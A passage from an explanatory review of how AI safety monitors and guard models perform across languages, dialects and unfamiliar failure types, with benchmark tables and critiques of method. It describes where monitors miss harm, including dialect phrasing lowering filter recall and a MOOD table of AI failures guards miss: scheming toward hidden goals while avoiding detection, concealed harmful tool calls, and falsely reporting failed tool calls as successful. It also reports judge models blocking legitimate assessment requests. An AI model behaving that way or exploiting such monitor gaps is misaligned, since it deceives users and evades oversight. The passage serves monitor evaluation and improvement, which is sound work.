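| Perspective API | 37.8% | 50.5% | 24.3% | 1.0% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 78.9% | 68.8% | 39.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 54.8% | 53.1% | 52.8% | 46.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 60.5% | 54.2% | 65.9% | 73.8% |
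| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 79.0% | 82.5% | 84.3% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 81.7% | 86.6% | 81.6% | 76.7% |
| Flagging everything | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

The lowest scores can only come from missed harmful items. About 1,030 of the items are harmful, so WildGuard's F1 of 2.3% in Tamil means it caught roughly a dozen. Amazon's filter caught about three in Tamil and three in Chinese. A shortage of Chinese text is unlikely to explain the Chinese result, so the default settings that Chua and colleagues used may not have covered Chinese.

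High scores are harder to interpret. Because 77% of the items are harmful, flagging everything would earn a higher F1 than the best average in the test, Qwen3Guard's 82.3%. F1 alone therefore can't show whether Qwen3Guard flags indiscriminately. Llama Guard 4 scores best in Tamil, but its false positive rate in Tamil rose to 45% on SEA-SafeguardBench, so over-flagging probably accounts for part of that score.

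The test puts four of the thirteen guards that Chua and colleagues scored at a disadvantage, because the model that wrote adversarial prompts aimed them at those four (the Amazon, Azure and OpenAI services and Llama Guard 3) and at a fifth guard that was not scored. The published confidence intervals are also implausibly narrow, at about 0.1 points either side. A test of this size should give around two points either side, so the difference between the averages for Qwen3Guard (82.3%) and gpt-oss-safeguard (81.7%) is best treated as a tie.

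RabakBench has no column for standard English, so Chua and colleagues compare WildGuard's average of 47.3% with the 86.1% its developers reported on English benchmarks. Those benchmarks have different content and a different share of harmful items, so the 39-point difference can't all be due to language. The drop from Singlish to Tamil is better evidence of a language effect, since both columns cover the same items.

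### African languages

AfriGuard has 9,940 test prompts, about a thousand in each of Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Azime and colleagues used the language model Grok 3 to generate scenarios set in the countries where people speak these languages, and to write two safe and two unsafe English prompts for each scenario. For a scenario about a fraudulent appeal for refugees in Goma, a safe prompt is a question about how to register a charity there, and an unsafe one is a request for a phishing email in the name of the UN refugee agency. The researchers used Google Translate to translate the prompts into the African languages, and annotators corrected the translations.

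Three native speakers per language labelled the prompts as safe or unsafe, and on average all three agreed on 98.8% of them. Where agreement was lower at first, Azime and colleagues asked the annotators to review their work without telling them which items were in dispute. Agreement was also high because Grok was instructed to generate requests that were either benign or highly dangerous or illegal, with nothing in between.

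The guards' results are worse than they look, because nearly half of them scored close to guessing on a task with few borderline cases. ShieldGemma's 9-billion-parameter version averaged a weighted F1 of 53.1% and outscored the version three times its size. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a general model with extra training on African languages, averaged 90.6%, so even a fairly small model can evidently classify these prompts.

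Some of the gap between guard models and general models may come from the set-up. Azime and colleagues averaged each model's results over the same five instructions, except for paid models, which got a single instruction. Guard models learn to answer in their own template, so unfamiliar instructions could put them at a disadvantage. But this wouldn't explain why a guard model does worse in Yoruba than in English under the same instructions.

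The gap between languages was often larger for the guards that were better at recognising unsafe requests. A guard that does badly in English has little room to do worse in Hausa, so a small gap doesn't show that a guard works well. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model rather than a specialised guard, also had a language gap, doing about 15 points worse in the African languages than on the English versions.

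Azime and colleagues also asked each model to sort prompts into ten kinds of harm, which matters to an operator who sends threats of violence to one team and fraud to another. No guard averaged above 33% in the African languages. No model they tested had an F1 above 17% on the category that covers manipulation and deception that may be legal.

### Guards that read a policy

UbuntuGuard tests whether a monitor can apply a written policy to a conversation. Abdullahi and colleagues started with questions that 155 professionals in six African countries, including doctors, teachers and lawyers, had written to provoke bad answers. GPT-5 turned each question into a policy of five to eight rules. Two other language models then wrote a conversation in which the chatbot obeys the rules and another in which it breaks at least one. Each conversation's label records which kind the models were told to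 write. The team used Google Translate to translate the policies and conversations into the target languages.

The results below are F1 scores. If about half of the conversations break their policy, as intended, a monitor that flagged every conversation would score about 67%.

| Monitor | Type | All English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
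| NeMoGuard (8B) | Fixed categories | 36.9% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Fixed categories | 50.2% | 44.5% | 37.6% |
| PolyGuard (7B) | Fixed, multilingual | 58.3% | 60.5% | 60.9% |
| CultureGuard (8B) | Fixed, multilingual | 86.8% | 69.9% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | Fixed, multilingual | 63.7% | 30.3% | 41.8% |
| DynaGuard (8B) | Reads the policy | 82.1% | 67.8% | 75.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | Reads the policy | 97.3% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
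| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | Reads the policy | 95.1% | 81.5% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (671B) | General model | 98.4% | 83.1% | 80.6% |

The fixed guards' low scores in English are weak evidence of how well they detect harm, because nobody trained them on these rules. For example, a chatbot can break a rule about recommending a doctor without producing anything that Llama Guard's categories cover. The changes along each row are more informative. PolyGuard's score hardly changes, but Abdullahi and colleagues found that PolyGuard and CultureGuard missed the largest share of violations in English, whereas most models missed more in the African languages. PolyGuard's stable score is therefore not evidence that it works well in any of these languages.

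Eleven of the fifteen models that Abdullahi and colleagues tested did worse when the policy was translated along with the conversation. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard lost nearly 30 points. This may be a reason to leave the policy in English, but the translated policies were also poor. The Igbo conversations averaged 92% for translation quality on an automatic scorer, while the Igbo policies averaged 43%. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded every conversation-policy pair in which either part scored 70% or below, which left 98 of the 388 Igbo pairs and 2,307 pairs in total. They set that cut-off after native speakers of four languages checked 20 pairs each, and applied it unchanged to the other languages. Mistakes in the remaining policies could still account for part of the drop.

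Results also differ among the African languages. When everything was translated, the models misjudged 24% of conversations in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. But only 39 test items are in Nyanja. For a single model, a 44% error rate on that many items has a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 59%, so the ranking of the worst languages is uncertain, though the gap between them and Swahili is probably real.

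### Where LLM judges and human raters disagree

Researchers often use an LLM to judge whether another model's answer is harmful, and a company can use one as a monitor in the same way. Both uses depend on the judge agreeing with people who speak the language. Government AI safety institutes and similar bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom jointly examined this agreement in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026). They used up to 699 prompts per language in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, with over 6,000 new translations in total. Two open models answered the prompts. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and annotators at the institutes then reviewed the answers themselves.

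Vij and colleagues concluded that an LLM judge is promising as a baseline but still needs human oversight, especially for subtle harms and answers that send mixed signals. The answers they observed suggest why. In Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. A judge that gives weight to the opening would pass such an answer. In Farsi, French, Japanese and Korean, models tended not to refuse bluntly, which the report attributes to politeness, and this could make refusals hard to recognise. Incoherent answers were more common in Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Partway through the exercise, the institutes added a "not applicable" label for cases that fitted neither verdict.

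Human verdicts weren't a perfect standard either. Most languages had few annotators, and some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. In some of the cases where the judge and a human disagreed, two humans would therefore also have disagreed, or one human would have given different verdicts on different days.

AfriGuard reports results for a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which labelled answers by safety and language quality, and also by type of behaviour, such as a proper refusal or harmful help. Reviewers rejected 5% of its safety-and-quality labels in Amharic, 6% in Swahili and 13% in Yoruba. They rejected 8%, 4% and 10% of its behaviour labels in the same languages. These results are good, but they probably overstate the judge's accuracy, because reviewers were asked whether they agreed with its labels, and people are more likely to accept a label they have been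 shown than to choose the same one independently.

For RabakBench, Chua and colleagues measured each model's agreement with the human consensus using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The three models they chose scored between 0.68 and 0.72. Researchers usually call that substantial agreement, but the benchmark could still contain a fair number of wrong labels, and a guard that tends to make the same mistakes as the labelling models could score higher because of them.

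A judge can also fail to give a verdict. When Azime and colleagues tested candidate judges, the judge models' own safety systems blocked many of the requests, even though the task was only to assess an answer. The table shows the share of judgments that failed or were blocked after up to three retries.

| Judge | Unsafe prompts, English | Unsafe prompts, African languages | Safe prompts, English | Safe prompts, African languages |
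|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.9% | 70.8% | 3.4% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.2% | 36.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

If an operator's software treats a missing verdict as permission to proceed, Gemini 3.8 Flash would let through more than a third of the unsafe African-language prompts on these figures, seven times the English rate. Software that treats a missing verdict as a flag would avoid this. With Gemini, it would have added no false alarms here, since none of the safe prompts triggered a block, but with Claude Fable 5 it would have flagged about one safe African-language prompt in nine.

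### Translated and locally written items

A translated test is the better way to measure a language gap because it keeps the request the same while the language changes, so a drop in recall must come from the language or the translation. However, translators carry over English names and situations, and often use rather formal wording. Vij and colleagues found literal translation insufficient and recommend adapting prompts to each culture, though they acknowledge that the versions may then no longer be equivalent.

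Translation can also make an item easier for monitors to classify. Four of the monitors in RabakBench, including Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, had a higher F1 on the Chinese translations than on the Singlish originals, probably because the translator replaced slang with more standard wording. Chua and colleagues cite a Singlish phrase about jumping onto the train tracks, which most monitors flagged as self-harm but local annotators read as ordinary frustration. A test made by translating English prompts into Singlish would probably not contain this phrase.

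Locally written prompts can reveal such mistakes, but they make it harder to identify the cause. If a monitor does badly on prompts that Thai speakers wrote about Thai life, the cause may be the language, the subject or how blunt the request is. SEA-SafeguardBench partly solves this by having native speakers choose 1,338 local topics, such as festivals, landmarks and public figures, and write safe and unsafe prompts about them in both their own language and English.

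The average gap between English and the local languages was 6.1 points of AUPRC on these prompts, nearly the same as the 5.7 points on the translated ones. For these languages, at least, testing on edited translations doesn't seem to have understated the gap by much. Individual monitors could still fail badly. The published scores imply that OpenAI's service caught about half of the harmful prompts on Singaporean topics in English but about 2% in Tamil.

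Local subject matter alone did not make the prompts hard to classify. In English, Llama Guard 3's AUPRC was 97.3% on prompts about local subjects and 93.9% on general prompts. Its score fell to 56.7% on another set of prompts that asked for content encouraging people to break local taboos, such as a newsletter telling citizens of Myanmar that they may touch monks without permission. Most monitors' scores also fell on this set, and Tasawong and colleagues interpreted this drop as a failure to understand local norms.

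Much of this is due to the labels, however. Four annotators judged each of these items, and those without a clear majority were labeled "sensitive". The main results count sensitive prompts as harmless. When Tasawong and colleagues left these prompts out, Llama Guard 3's AUPRC rose from 56.7% to 89.9%. Its F1 on the Myanmar prompts, its worst result in English, rose from 16.9% to 62.5%. Only about eight of the 215 Myanmar prompts count as harmful, so a few dozen flags on sensitive prompts were enough to lower the score sharply. Tasawong and colleagues argue that sensitive cases are the main challenge and should stay in. That's reasonable, but flagging a prompt that local people disagree about is a different kind of mistake from missing a bomb recipe.

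None of the African test sets consists of messages that people wrote in an African language. A model first wrote the AfriGuard prompts in English, and UbuntuGuard started from professionals' questions in English. Both therefore measure how monitors handle local topics in translated language, not how they handle the spelling, slang and mixing of languages in real Hausa or Wolof messages.

### How far the results agree

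Tamil and Burmese were the hardest languages on SEA-SafeguardBench, most monitors scored lowest on Tamil in RabakBench, and Swahili was easier than Nyanja or Luganda on UbuntuGuard. But the size of the gap depends far more on the monitor than on the language. On the same Tamil items, Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 83.3% and WildGuard 2.3%. An operator therefore can't infer how well its own monitor will do in a language from how hard that language generally is.

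The same guard can perform well on one benchmark and poorly on another. Qwen3Guard did well in all four RabakBench languages, and its AUPRC on the general SEA-SafeguardBench prompts was 94.1% in English and 90.6% in the regional languages. On UbuntuGuard, its F1 fell from 63.7% in English to between 30% and 42% in African languages. UbuntuGuard differs in task as well as language, and Qwen3Guard's mediocre English score suggests that applying unfamiliar rules was a large part of the problem. Llama Guard models mostly missed harm in African languages, whereas Llama Guard 4 over-flagged heavily in Tamil and Burmese. Whether a guard misses harm or over-flags in one language is therefore a poor guide to its errors in another, and a single threshold adjustment for all non-English text could worsen performance in some languages.

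The evidence is also mixed on whether general models make better monitors than specialised guards. General models did better on AfriGuard and mostly did better on UbuntuGuard. On SEA-SafeguardBench, GPT-4o led on general prompts in the regional languages with an AUPRC of 92.3%, but Qwen3Guard, a specialised guard, was close behind and beat it at judging responses, by 89.8% to 88.2%. Some general models' high recall comes with more false alarms, as Gemma 3's results show. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since the leading commercial models had low rates of both false positives and false negatives on AfriGuard.

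Several of the guards are still used for comparison. AfriGuard, from October 2026, tests Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard, PolyGuard and DynaGuard. It doesn't include Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard, both from October 2025, which were the strongest on RabakBench. The claim that guards fail in African languages therefore rests mainly on older designs. The figures for commercial filters are the most likely to be out of date, because OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon can change a service after it was tested without changing its name. A given version of an open guard stays the same, so anyone who still runs the tested version of WildGuard will get the same misses in Tamil. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 are old by now, and even the judges that Azime and colleagues tried have successors.

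## Dialects and mentions of social groups

Even in English, which has more labelled safety data than any other language, monitors make different mistakes depending on the dialect of a text and the social groups it mentions. Some of the earliest evidence came from hate-speech classifiers for Twitter, which flagged too much harmless text in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them.

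### African American English in hate-speech data

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. Twitter doesn't record dialect, so the paper estimated it with a model that other researchers had built from 60 million geolocated tweets and census data on race. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

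They then trained a classifier on each collection. These are the results for the smaller one, where "white-aligned" means wording associated with white Americans:

| Measure | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Not labelled offensive by annotators, but flagged as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Labelled offensive or hateful by annotators, but passed as harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |

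Accuracy alone makes the classifier look better on African American English. Annotators had probably labelled most of those tweets offensive, so predicting "offensive" was usually right. The classifier also missed a smaller share of the offensive tweets in that dialect, which suggests that it tended to give its tweets high scores.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found similar gaps in a wider range of data. They trained a simple word-count classifier on each of five collections, including the two that Sap and colleagues used, and ran each one on tweets by people who wrote mostly in one of the two dialects. The classifier trained on the smaller shared collection labelled 17.3% of the African American English tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the white-aligned ones. The classifier trained on the larger shared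 collection labelled 17.8% and 8.0% abusive, respectively.

Nobody had labelled these new tweets, so the figures are flag rates rather than false positive rates, and some of the gap could reflect real differences in what people wrote. Davidson and colleagues therefore also compared tweets that contained the same keyword. Most gaps shrank, and a few reversed. But among tweets with a common sexist insult, the classifier trained on the larger collection still labelled 7.4% of those in African American English as hate speech, against 2.7% of the others.

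Part of the problem came from how researchers gathered the tweets. Davidson and colleagues note that African American English was over-represented in the smaller collection, because the collection started from a list of hate-speech terms, some of which are common in the dialect. A classifier trained on it would have had many examples of African American English but probably too few ordinary, harmless ones.

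Annotators' judgements were also part of the problem. Sap and colleagues showed 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and the third was asked to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, the first group answered that the tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% in the group shown the dialect and 30.1% in the group asked to consider race. The experiment shows that labels depend on what annotators know about the author. It doesn't establish which answers were right, because some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced and three-quarters of all the workers were white.

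Expert annotators don't necessarily solve this. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled one of Davidson and colleagues' five collections, but the classifier trained on it still classified African American English tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones (2.3% against 1.2%). Biased labels also distort the measured error rates. If annotators wrongly mark a harmless tweet as offensive, a classifier that flags it is counted as correct, so the actual false positive rate in African American English could be higher than the measured 46.3%.

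### Image-generator filters in five English dialects

More recent monitors can err in the opposite direction. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) audited filters that check requests to image generators. The audit started with 4,616 prompts in standard American English, 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless. GPT-5.4 rewrote each one in African American, Chicano (Spanish-influenced), Singaporean (Singlish), Indian and Jamaican English, producing 23,080 dialect versions.

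They tested three text filters. NSFW-T is a small language model trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. LatentGuard measures how close a prompt is to a list of harmful concepts. It is a different method from the similarly named probe that Karne rebuilt. The third filter is OpenAI's moderation service. The table gives recall and then the false positive rate, calculated from the published changes relative to standard English.

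| Variety | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 71.6% / 15.6% | 37.3% / 3.8% | 30.0% / 0.2% |
| African American | 88.1% / 32.4% | 52.4% / 8.1% | 26.9% / 0.1% |
| Chicano | 76.1% / 43.8% | 45.2% / 2.8% | 28.2% / 0.2% |
| Singaporean | 74.1% / 21.3% | 41.9% / 8.6% | 28.5% / 0.3% |
| Indian | 69.4% / 15.7% | 34.6% / 1.3% | 29.8% / 0.2% |
| Jamaican | 73.2% / 8.0% | 41.7% / 6.5% | 25.4% / 0.2% |

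Different monitors can therefore make opposite errors on the same dialect. Compared with standard English, NSFW-T flagged twice as many harmless prompts in African American English, while OpenAI's service missed more harmful ones. An auditor who measured only false positives would find OpenAI's service equally good in every dialect. NSFW-T would appear to work better in Chicano English than in standard English if the auditor measured only recall, even though it flagged nearly half of the harmless Chicano English prompts.

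A single filter's false positive rate can also rise in one dialect and fall in another. NSFW-T's almost tripled in Chicano English and halved in Jamaican English. Flagging a harmful prompt is correct, although Kim and colleagues describe LatentGuard as over-flagging harmful prompts in dialect. LatentGuard disadvantages speakers of African American English because its false positive rate rises from 3.8% to 8.1%.

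Looking at both error rates also helps to distinguish a shift in scores from a loss of accuracy. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in every group, NSFW-T's mean scores for harmful and harmless prompts are about 1.6 standard deviations apart in both standard and African American English, but both means are higher in African American English. In Chicano English the gap falls to 0.9, equivalent to a drop in AUROC from about 87% to 73%, so NSFW-T is worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones in that dialect.

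OpenAI's gap is smaller. Its recall was 4.6 points lower in Jamaican English than in standard English, so it missed about 100 more of the 2,216 harmful prompts. But it already missed 70% of them in standard English. More than a third of the harmful prompts involve cartoon characters, logos, political figures or political metaphors, which a general moderation service may not treat as harmful.

Dialect prompts that a safety filter misses can still produce harmful images. When Kim and colleagues ran the prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4 without safeguards, automated harm scores for the images barely changed between dialects. They also tested two safeguards that alter the image instead of flagging the prompt. PromptGuard, which adds learned safety text to the prompt's internal representation, visibly distorted about 20% of the images for harmless standard prompts and between 40% and 50% for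 harmless dialect prompts. Safe Latent Diffusion, which intervenes while the image is forming, distorted no more than 1% in any variety. They measured distortion as a drop in similarity between image and request, so some of these cases may be changes of style or layout.

### The control with typing errors

A filter might react to dialect only because the text looks unfamiliar. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to each standard prompt by replacing, deleting or swapping letters. They adjusted the number of errors until the altered prompt was as far from the original as the dialect version was, according to CLIP, a model that represents text and images as lists of numbers. They repeated this with five random sets of errors and calculated

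dialect-specific effect = change with dialect − change with typing errors.

Chicano English raised NSFW-T's false positive rate by 28.2 points, while typing errors lowered it by 0.1 points on the Chicano-matched prompts, so the dialect-specific effect was 28.3 points. One description of a passenger train at a station scored 0.15 in standard English and 0.93 in Chicano English, where the train's lights were "all glowing and stuff". The five versions with typing errors scored between 0.05 and 0.16.

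The typing-error control explains much more of OpenAI's gap. OpenAI's recall fell by 4.6 points in Jamaican English, but typing errors alone lowered it by 2.8 points, leaving a dialect-specific effect of 1.8 points. Typing errors also account for most of LatentGuard's extra false positives in African American English, and in Jamaican English they raised its false positive rate by more than the dialect did.

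The control therefore rules out the idea that NSFW-T flags anything unusual, but it doesn't prove that dialect grammar causes every remaining difference. CLIP's measure of distance may not match what the filters react to, and a typing error can garble the word that makes a prompt harmful. For example, misspelling both adjectives in a prompt about a "grotesque, fleshy monster" lowered its NSFW-T score from 0.77 to 0.13. So subtracting the effect of typing errors may overstate how strongly a filter responds to dialect on harmful prompts, though this is much less of a problem on harmless ones.

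GPT-5.4 may also have changed the meaning of the prompts when translating them into dialect. Kim and colleagues tested this by having a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate the dialect prompts back into standard English. OpenAI's service gave the original and the back-translation the same verdict in 98.9% of pairs, and a model that compares meanings judged 98.5% of pairs to have the same content. This is good evidence against large changes in meaning, but it doesn't establish that the dialect was natural, because a fluent translator can remove odd wording when translating back. No native speaker wrote or checked the prompts, and Kim and colleagues accept that the prompts may contain stereotypes. GPT-5.4 also refused to translate some sexual and violent prompts, so the test included fewer of them.

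Outside English, Kim and colleagues tested only OpenAI's service. Recall fell from 31.9% in standard German to 24.1% in Bavarian, and from 27.7% in Modern Standard Arabic to 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. False positives stayed below 0.5% throughout. The Bavarian drop is larger than any English drop, but these prompts were also machine-made, and the test had no control with typing errors. A filter that Kim and colleagues trained only on standard English also over-flagged harmless dialect prompts, so training data is a likely cause of at least some of the English results.

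### LLM judges and dialect

Larger and more general models can also have blind spots on dialects. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3, to rate the toxicity of 380 sentences from 1 to 5. Each sentence came in 60 varieties from ten groups of related languages and dialects. Machine translation and rule-based software produced nearly all the versions, and one Bengali speaker from Dhaka supplied the only natural speech.

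They measured a judge's consistency as

consistency = 1 − (typical difference between ratings) / 4,

where 4 is the largest possible difference. GPT-4.1 scored 90.8% when they compared its ratings of a dialect with its ratings of the standard variety, which means the two typically differed by about 0.4 points. Compared with human ratings, it scored only 57.2%, or a difference of about 1.7 points, the worst of the five. So the model that was steadiest across languages and dialects also agreed least with people. Consistency is easy to achieve without being right, since a judge that rated every sentence 3 would score 100%. The measure also ignores the direction of a difference, so a low score could mean more misses or more false alarms.

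Some judges often failed to return a usable rating. Gemma 3 gave valid ratings in all 60 varieties for only 13 of the 380 sentences, and Mistral's NeMo model did so for 61. Their consistency scores are therefore based on very few sentences.

An earlier version of the paper from 2024 tested three older models and reported accuracy for each English dialect. When ratings were grouped into three levels, a smaller NeMo model matched the human label for 63.5% of sentences in standard English and for 58.3% to 61.6% in ten other varieties. Chicano English had the smallest drop, although it was the variety in which NSFW-T raised the most false alarms. The two tests used different models, tasks and texts. Faisal and colleagues' software applied grammatical rules, while GPT-5.4 also added slang and filler, so the sentences labelled "Chicano English" in one test may have little in common with those in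 the other.

Dialect can affect a judge's verdict more than an explicit mention of the speaker's identity. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma et al., 2025) added either dialect features or a phrase naming the speaker's linguistic identity to texts, then had four language models classify the texts as hateful or not. Dialect features changed the verdict more often, and larger models were more stable. Factors other than size also matter. *DIA-HARM* (Lucas, White et al., 2026) tested disinformation detectors on 50 English dialects and found that mDeBERTa, a fairly small multilingual model, averaged an F1 of 97.2% when transferring between dialects, while RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa failed on dialect text. XLM-RoBERTa is also multilingual, so training on many languages can't fully explain mDeBERTa's result.

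In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two open models refused more often when a user claimed to be Black, and almost never when the instruction was in African American English or Singlish. They call the second result a "dialect jailbreak". But the prompts were openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, which a model would usually have no good reason to refuse. The low refusal rate therefore doesn't show that writing in dialect gets a model to give dangerous help, or that a separate monitor would miss that help.

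### Texts that mention a social group

A text can also trigger false alarms because of whom it mentions. Davidson and colleagues describe an earlier finding that Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's parent company, gave high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" had appeared disproportionately often in toxic training examples.

Reclaimed slurs cause a similar problem. Sabadin and colleagues cite a test of two fine-tuned models and two commercial services on harmless sentences in which people use slurs about themselves or in solidarity. The monitors classified only about 18% to 40% of these sentences correctly, and the commercial services did worst. The monitors handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because their training data included many examples of it.

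Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, compared four commercial services (OpenAI's, Perspective, Google Cloud's and Clarifai's) on online comments labelled by gender, ethnicity, disability and sexual orientation. They didn't test religion separately. Their main measure was the demographic parity gap,

gap = |share flagged in the minority group − share flagged in the majority group|.

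For OpenAI's service, the gap was 3.3 points for disability, 5.1 for ethnicity, 7.4 for gender and 13.2 for sexual orientation. The gap was also largest for sexual orientation on the other services. Google's service ranked as the fairest of the four.

These gaps are weak evidence of error, because the share of harmful comments differs between groups, as it does in CivilComments. On that dataset, a monitor that made no mistakes would have a 14-point gap between comments that mention Muslims and comments that mention Christians, which is larger than any of OpenAI's gaps. Flagging every comment would produce no gap, and Google's service did flag more comments than the others. Achara and Chhabra also calculated the gap among comments that portrayed a group negatively, which is a fairer comparison but still doesn't separate misses from false alarms.

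The ranking also changed with the threshold. When Achara and Chhabra raised it from 0.5 to 0.7, Perspective's gaps shrank and Google's grew. Combining attributes had mixed effects. Among comments that mention both a gender and an ethnicity, OpenAI's gap for gender fell from 7.4 to 3.5 points, while its gap for ethnicity rose from 5.1 to 10.4.

### Whether over-flagging also weakens safety

Sabadin and colleagues argue against researchers' usual practice of treating over-flagging as a fairness problem and missed harm as a separate safety problem. In their view, both errors arise when a monitor classifies a text by its vocabulary and surface form instead of by what the text does, so a remedy for one can worsen the other. If an operator makes a monitor less sensitive to stop it flagging a dialect, speakers of that dialect also lose protection from real abuse.

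Over-flagging in one dialect could weaken a monitor for all users if the operator responds by raising the threshold for everyone. Suppose speakers of Chicano English complain about NSFW-T, and the operator raises the threshold until the false positive rate in that dialect falls from 43.8% to 15.6%, the current rate for standard English. Assuming again that scores are normally distributed, recall would fall from 76% to 44% in Chicano English and from 72% to 39% in standard English.

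The claim that over-flagging pushes thresholds up assumes that operators notice the over-flagging. A rare dialect barely changes the overall false positive rate, so over-flagging may continue to burden its speakers without affecting the threshold. The claim is plausible but untested, since none of these studies tracked how operators respond to complaints about dialect.

The evidence also only partly supports the claim of a shared cause. Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that most evidence of over-flagging comes from English dialects, while most evidence of missed harm comes from low-resource languages. In only one of the five open systems they tested was the most over-flagged language also the most under-protected. In Kim and colleagues' audit, by contrast, no filter was significantly worse on both counts in the same dialect.

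The people harmed by a monitor's errors also differ by type of content. Davidson and colleagues point out that monitors for hate speech and harassment often silence the people they were meant to protect. When a monitor misses a request for dangerous images or instructions, the victims could be anyone, and over-flagging a dialect does not protect its speakers in particular.

Whether reducing false alarms makes a filter less safe depends largely on why they occur. NSFW-T scores prompts in African American English too high, but its scores separate harmful from harmless prompts as well as they do in standard English. A higher threshold for that dialect alone would lower false positives to 15.6% and leave recall at about 73%, slightly above its recall in standard English. The same correction in Chicano English would leave recall at 44%. Until the operator had a better filter for Chicano English,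 it would have to accept more misses or more false alarms.

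## Unfamiliar situations and indirect wording

Monitors also have blind spots in standard English, when the situation or the wording of a request is rare. When an AI agent lies about a failed tool call, every word may be common, but a guard model with no such lies in its training data may not recognise the harm. Researchers call inputs that are unlike the monitor's training data "out of distribution".

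### Seven failures left out of the training data

Published guard models are hard to test on unfamiliar harm because their developers have already trained them on large safety datasets. A researcher would first have to discover several new kinds of failure, and developers would probably add those to the training data for the next generation of guards. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own guards on data that left out certain known failures.

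Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has a training set of 85,164 conversations. They took prompts from an existing dataset, had a language model write answers with varying degrees of harm, and used a second model's harm scores to label each conversation safe or unsafe. They then trained guards from six pretrained models, three sizes each of Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of safe test conversations of the same kind as the training data. These are the results for the guard built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2:

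| Test set | What the assistant does | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | Gives the kinds of harmful answer that appear in training | 90.8% |
| Controlling | Steers users into actions that harm them | 82.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 49.9% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request that the user has disguised | 46.3% |
| Scheming | Plans to pursue a hidden harmful goal and avoid detection | 37.1% |
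| Hidden tool calls | Makes a harmful tool call, such as sending out user data, and conceals it | 2.8% |
| Missing tools | Reports that a failed tool call worked, or pretends to have a tool it lacks | 0.6% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security holes | 0.0% |

Feng and colleagues report an average recall of 38.8%, but this includes the familiar harm. The average for the seven unfamiliar failures alone is 31.3%.

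The guard caught only about 9 of the 1,458 conversations about missing tools. A false report of success contains the same words as a true one, so to detect it a guard has to connect it to an error message earlier in the conversation. Feng and colleagues explain that tool calls in the training data always succeeded and were labelled "safe", so the guard learned to treat all tool calls as safe.

Recall on controlling answers may be high partly because similar answers appeared in training. Feng and colleagues used a language model to search a sample of the training conversations for each failure. It flagged controlling behaviour in 7.8% of the conversations and every other failure in at most 2.9%. They attribute most of these matches to the search model's mistakes, but some may be real.

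Commercial guards are trained on far more varied data, so their recall on these failures could be much higher. To test whether variety helps with failures missing from the training data, Feng and colleagues added some of the test sets to it. They compared one guard trained on six of the failures with six guards trained on one each, counting a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. The single guard did much better on scheming (82% against 58%) and hidden tool calls (41% against 24%), but slightly worse on jailbreaks (61% against 69%), and it caught only 2% of the insecure code.

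Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some failures but not reliably, but their comparison may understate the benefit. Each of the six guards had its own 1% false positive rate, so together they could flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations, compared with 1% for the single guard.

### Adding a measure of unfamiliarity

As a remedy, Feng and colleagues score how unusual a conversation is and add that to the guard's score. They tested several measures of unfamiliarity, and two worked best.

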